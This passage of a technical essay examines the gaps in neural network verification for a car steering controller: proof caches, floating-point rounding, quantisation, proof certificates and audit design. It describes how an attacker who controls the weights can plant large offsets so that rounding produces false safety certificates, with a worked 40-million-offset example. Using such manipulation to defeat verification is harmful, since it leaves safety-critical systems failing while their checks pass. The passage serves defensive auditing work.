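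The manual doesn't list parameter values or the compiler and verifier versions among the index's contents. The parameter values do affect the queries, but they are hard to recognise there. A forecast limit of $L$ appears in the car's queries as $4 - L$ and $4 + L$, so 1.25 becomes 2.75 and 5.25. It is also unclear whether editing the specification invalidates a cached result. According to the manual, `validate` fails if someone moves or renames the specification, but the manual describes recalculating only the hashes of networks and datasets.

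None of the listed cache contents describe the loss. A passing network's cache contains the same kinds of information whether the network was trained with the compiled loss or, like the vancomycin network, on examples alone. The hash therefore ties the verdict to the weights, but it doesn't show which loss was used to train them.

For image networks, the cache may include a hash of the training images, because a robustness specification can refer to them. The hash identifies the images around which the verifier checked the property, but it is not evidence that the network learned from them.

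A training record could fill part of this gap. A script could automatically record hashes of the specification, training script, data, starting weights and finished file, along with the compiler version, chosen logic, random seed and weight of each loss term. This record would show that the training code called the compiled loss, but not that the loss affected the network. The image experiments suggested that a logical loss can be present throughout training and have no effect on the resulting network.

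### From the verified file to the running program

The verdict also concerns an idealised network. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between that network and the running program the "implementation gap". The gap starts with the conversion to ONNX, which they describe as largely manual and unverified. Most publications assume that a guarantee about the ONNX version extends to the original, and there is no translation back. A team can avoid this assumption by deploying the ONNX file itself, but the program that runs the file still has to carry out the arithmetic.

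That arithmetic is usually floating point, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating point, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ twice leaves $2^{53}$, while adding 2 once gives $2^{53} + 2$. An ONNX file does not fix this order, so the software that runs it may split a sum across processors, merge layers or choose between several algorithms for the same operation.

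*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that these differences can invalidate a verified result. Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each of 64 test images, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the predicted class. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the class, and randomly changed small patches of pixels by up to 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

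A search across five implementations of the same networks found a misclassified image in 82 of 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases for a fast graphics-card algorithm with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of 64 for a method based on matrix multiplication. Since the weights were identical, a hash of the weight file could not have distinguished an implementation that was safe on a given image from one that was not.

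Jia and Rinard had to dim their images until the verifier could only just prove the network robust on them, so their success rate doesn't apply to ordinary images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that started from unaltered test images and succeeded within the distance certified for each one.

The latest evidence separates rounding in the network from rounding in the tool that checks it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier bounds how quickly the scores can change as the image changes, and approves an image if the top class leads by more than the scores can change within the permitted distance. Because this method is cautious, one might expect it to leave enough room for rounding in the network.

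Murray found false certificates caused by rounding for all three image classifiers, but only for changes of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image. The search was incomplete, but it suggests that rounding is a minor risk for normally trained networks.

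The risk is much greater if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a colour-image classifier with a similar change, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

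The same trick works on the car. Consider a controller that takes its readings in metres and computes

$$y = \max(0,\ p - 2x + 40{,}000{,}000) - 40{,}000{,}000.$$

In real arithmetic this is the ideal controller, whose forecast is always zero, so neither query has a solution. But consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers near 40 million are 4 apart. If the readings are 0.1 and then 1, the correction should be −1.9, but the program rounds the sum inside the brackets to exactly 40,000,000 and outputs 0. The forecast is then 1.9, and the car can end up 65 centimetres off the road. The hash matches, and the Agda proof still holds for the idealised network.

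For an ordinary controller, a small safety margin may be enough. If every value inside the network stays below 16, each 32-bit rounding changes a value by less than a millionth of a metre. An engineer could verify a forecast limit of 1.249 metres and leave a millimetre for rounding. But Jia and Rinard rightly warn that a margin guarantees nothing until someone has calculated how large the errors can get, and a millimetre would be useless for the controller described above.

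Murray gives such a calculation for image classifiers. It bounds how far the floating-point scores can differ from the real ones anywhere in the permitted region, then requires the top class to lead by that much more. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but ran the experiments with a separate Python implementation that has no proof. Anyone relying on the results has to trust that this implementation matches the theory, as with Vehicle's compiler.

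Another approach is to verify the program's source code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In runs without models of the mathematical library, ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 tasks. CBMC settled 371 correctly and wrongly reported a fault in another 121. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs correct, which is more dangerous than reporting a fault that isn't there. This approach covers more of the chain, but it is not yet a practical replacement for specialised verifiers.

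The order of operations is another difficulty, because it can vary between machines running the same source code. In slides, the car-parts company Continental (2026) announced a verifier that allows for different orders, but in February its results were still awaiting publication.

### Eight-bit networks

Small devices often run quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, commonly as 8-bit integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, which removes one source of variation between machines. But quantisation changes the function the network computes, so a verifier's verdict on the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one.

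Suppose an 8-bit version of the ideal controller rounds each reading to one of 256 levels between −4 and 4 metres, and each output to one of 256 levels between −9.75 and 9.75. Rounding can then change a reading by up to 1.6 centimetres and the output by up to 3.8, so the forecast can be wrong by about 8.5 centimetres. The ideal controller can tolerate this error, but a controller whose worst verified forecast was 1.2 metres might not. Rounding the weights as well would add more error.

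Verifying the quantised network itself is safer, but it requires solvers for integers or bits instead of real numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that even verifiers designed for floating point may not work for quantised networks. Vehicle's language assumes real numbers, and Daggitt and colleagues call quantisation an open problem.

Jia and Rinard describe how quantisation could make a program match the network that the verifier examined. If every weight and every value entering a layer is a multiple of 1/16, every product and every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the implementation's total error is always below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact sum. However, training an accurate network under these restrictions may be harder.

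### Certificates that a small program can check

A team also has to trust the verifier, which is a large program optimised for speed. Running the network can confirm a counterexample, but not an UNSAT verdict. A proof certificate for an UNSAT verdict records enough of the verifier's reasoning for a much simpler program to check.

For the car, a certificate can be very short. The controller $y = -1.8x + 0.9p$, from the example of certified training, has a forecast of $0.2x - 0.1p$. One query therefore asks for readings with

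$$0.2x - 0.1p \ge 1.25.$$

Both readings lie within ±3.25. Multiplying $x \le 3.25$ by 0.2 and $-p \le 3.25$ by 0.1, then adding the results, gives

$$0.2x - 0.1p \le 0.975.$$

No readings can satisfy both conditions. The multipliers 0.2 and 0.1 are the certificate. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and a certificate may need separate multipliers for each case the verifier considered, so it can become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) identifies proof size as a limit on the use of certificates and looks for ways to make proofs smaller. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving that the result carries over to the original.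 That work is still in progress.

Marabou can produce certificates, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe two programs that check them. One is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. The other runs in Imandra with exact arithmetic, which makes it more reliable but slower. *PICID* (2025) says that, to its authors' knowledge, only one checker has been formally proved correct, and that it is restricted to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. *PICID* instead produces certificates in a standard format, so that existing checkers can read them.

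In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) argues that languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR need certificates because their compilers rely on verifiers. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring whether certificates could replace the hashes in Vehicle's proof cache. This may be feasible sooner for the car's controller than for image networks because the controller is small.

A certificate would turn one trusted link in the chain into a checked one. It wouldn't show that the query was right.

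### Six faults under two arrangements

The next table compares a single Vehicle specification with a loss and query written separately by hand. It assumes that a mistake in the handwritten version affects either the loss or the query, but not both. The comparison comes from reasoning about the car example, not from an experiment.

| Fault | One specification | Handwritten loss and query |
|---|---|---|
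| Forecast limit typed as 1.52 instead of 1.25 | The verifier misses it, but a system proof exposes it | The verifier probably exposes a mistake in the loss but misses one in the query |
| Wrong rescaling | The verifier misses it, unless correctly rescaled training examples conflict with the loss | The verifier usually exposes it, because the loss and query then disagree |
| Compiler bug that affects only one output | The verifier probably exposes a bad loss but misses a query that is too lenient | There is no compiler, but a person can make the same mistake |
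| Bug in compiler code that the loss and query share | The verifier misses it, and a system proof may miss it too | There is no compiler, but one person can misread the requirement twice |
| Logical loss given zero weight | If the network passes, nothing exposes it | If the network passes, nothing exposes it |
| Weights changed after verification | The hash exposes a change to the recorded file, but not to a separate copy in the car | Nothing exposes it unless the team stores its own hash |

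Writing the loss separately does little to protect the query from a mistyped limit. If the loss uses the intended limit of 1.25 and the query uses 1.52, a network trained to the stricter limit passes and the mistake goes unnoticed. Having two texts helps only if the query is stricter than the loss or someone compares them. The query's limit is about as likely to be mistyped in a single specification, but the mistake then also affects training, so nothing discourages forecasts between 1.25 and 1.52.

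The system proof reverses this comparison. The induction needs the limit of 1.25, so the Agda proof fails. This failure reveals the mistake because Vehicle exports the theorem from the same text as the queries. If an engineer had written the theorem separately by hand, it would probably contain the correct 1.25. The proof would then succeed, and the mistake in the query would remain. This is the best argument for a common origin, but it applies only to teams that do the system proof.

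Wrong rescaling gives the opposite result. Suppose the specification contains $(x + 5)/10$ while the car's software correctly uses $(x + 4)/8$. The loss, the queries and the Agda theorem all contain the same mistake, so they agree. The training examples may reveal the mistake if they passed through the car's software. A network that learned the ideal controller from those examples would break the forecast limit according to the specification, and the verifier would reject it. With a handwritten loss and query, a rescaling mistake in either one would normally cause a similar conflict.

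The effect of a bug in shared compiler code depends on where the bug is. Suppose the compiler drops the lower limit from double inequalities such as $-1.25 < F < 1.25$. If this happens early enough to affect the Agda export, the induction fails because it needs both limits. If it happens in code that only the loss and queries share, the exported theorem keeps both limits, and Agda accepts a result that the verifier never established.

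Protection against changed weights depends little on a common origin. A team with handwritten queries could also hash its weight file in a few lines of code. Vehicle makes the check automatic and connects it to the proof.

### Consistency

A stronger trace can mean that the loss, the query and the theorem express the same requirement, that the requirement influenced the weights, or that the weights satisfy it. A common origin helps keep the loss, the query and the theorem consistent. It helps show that the requirement influenced the weights only if the training script uses the loss, and it does little to show that the weights satisfy the requirement.

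Engineers can test consistency for the car without training anything. The controller

$$y = p - 2x + k$$

has a forecast of exactly $k$ for every pair of readings. According to the requirement, it should pass if $k$ lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, and fail otherwise. Someone who has read only the plain requirement could build one such controller for each value of $k$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, then run both the compiled loss and the queries on all of them.

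This test would expose the mistyped limit, because controllers with $k = 1.3$, $1.4$ and $1.5$ would pass. The controller with $k = -1.3$ would expose a missing lower limit. If the tester built the controllers around the car's actual rescaling code, the test would also expose a wrong rescaling in the specification, since even $k = 0$ would fail. It wouldn't test the permitted range of readings, because that would need controllers that fail only near ±3.25. The test provides some of the independence that a common origin removes, because the expected answers come from a person instead of the compiler.

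The fault table rests on reasoning. A broader experiment would provide evidence by planting known mistakes in many specifications and handwritten pairs of losses and queries, then counting how many each team found.

### Influence on the weights

To test whether the requirement influenced the weights, engineers have to train the network more than once. They could train several controllers with a limit of 1.25 in the compiled loss, several with 1.0 and several with 0.75, keeping everything else the same. They could then find each controller's worst forecast by running queries with different limits. If the worst forecasts fall along with the training limit, the requirement influenced the weights. If they don't, the loss probably had little effect, even if every controller passes.

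Several random seeds are necessary because training results vary between runs. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking computations across different hardware, describes earlier systems that log rounding decisions so that someone else can replay a training run exactly. It adds that this takes considerable computing and engineering effort.

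For a controller as small as the car's, it may be practical to replay training exactly on one processor. An auditor could repeat the recorded training run and check that the new weight file has the same hash as the original. They could then repeat it without the logical loss. If the hash still matched, the logical loss had no effect on the weights.

This shows influence on the file as a whole, but it doesn't identify particular weights that keep the car on the road, so the link is less specific than the one a comment gives beside a line of code.

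### Compliance of the deployed weights

Compliance doesn't depend on how the network was trained. An auditor would check the UNSAT results with a certificate or a second verifier, calculate a bound on the rounding errors, and compare the hashes of the verified file and the file in the car. The auditor would also feed known readings in metres into the car's software and compare its corrections with those of a high-precision reference program. Disagreements could reveal different rescaling code, a faulty export or an unexpected change in the arithmetic.

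The audit itself should be tested, and the controller with the 40 million offset is a useful test case. It passes both queries in real arithmetic and would pass the hash check. If the audit accepts it for 32-bit hardware, the audit does not account for rounding.
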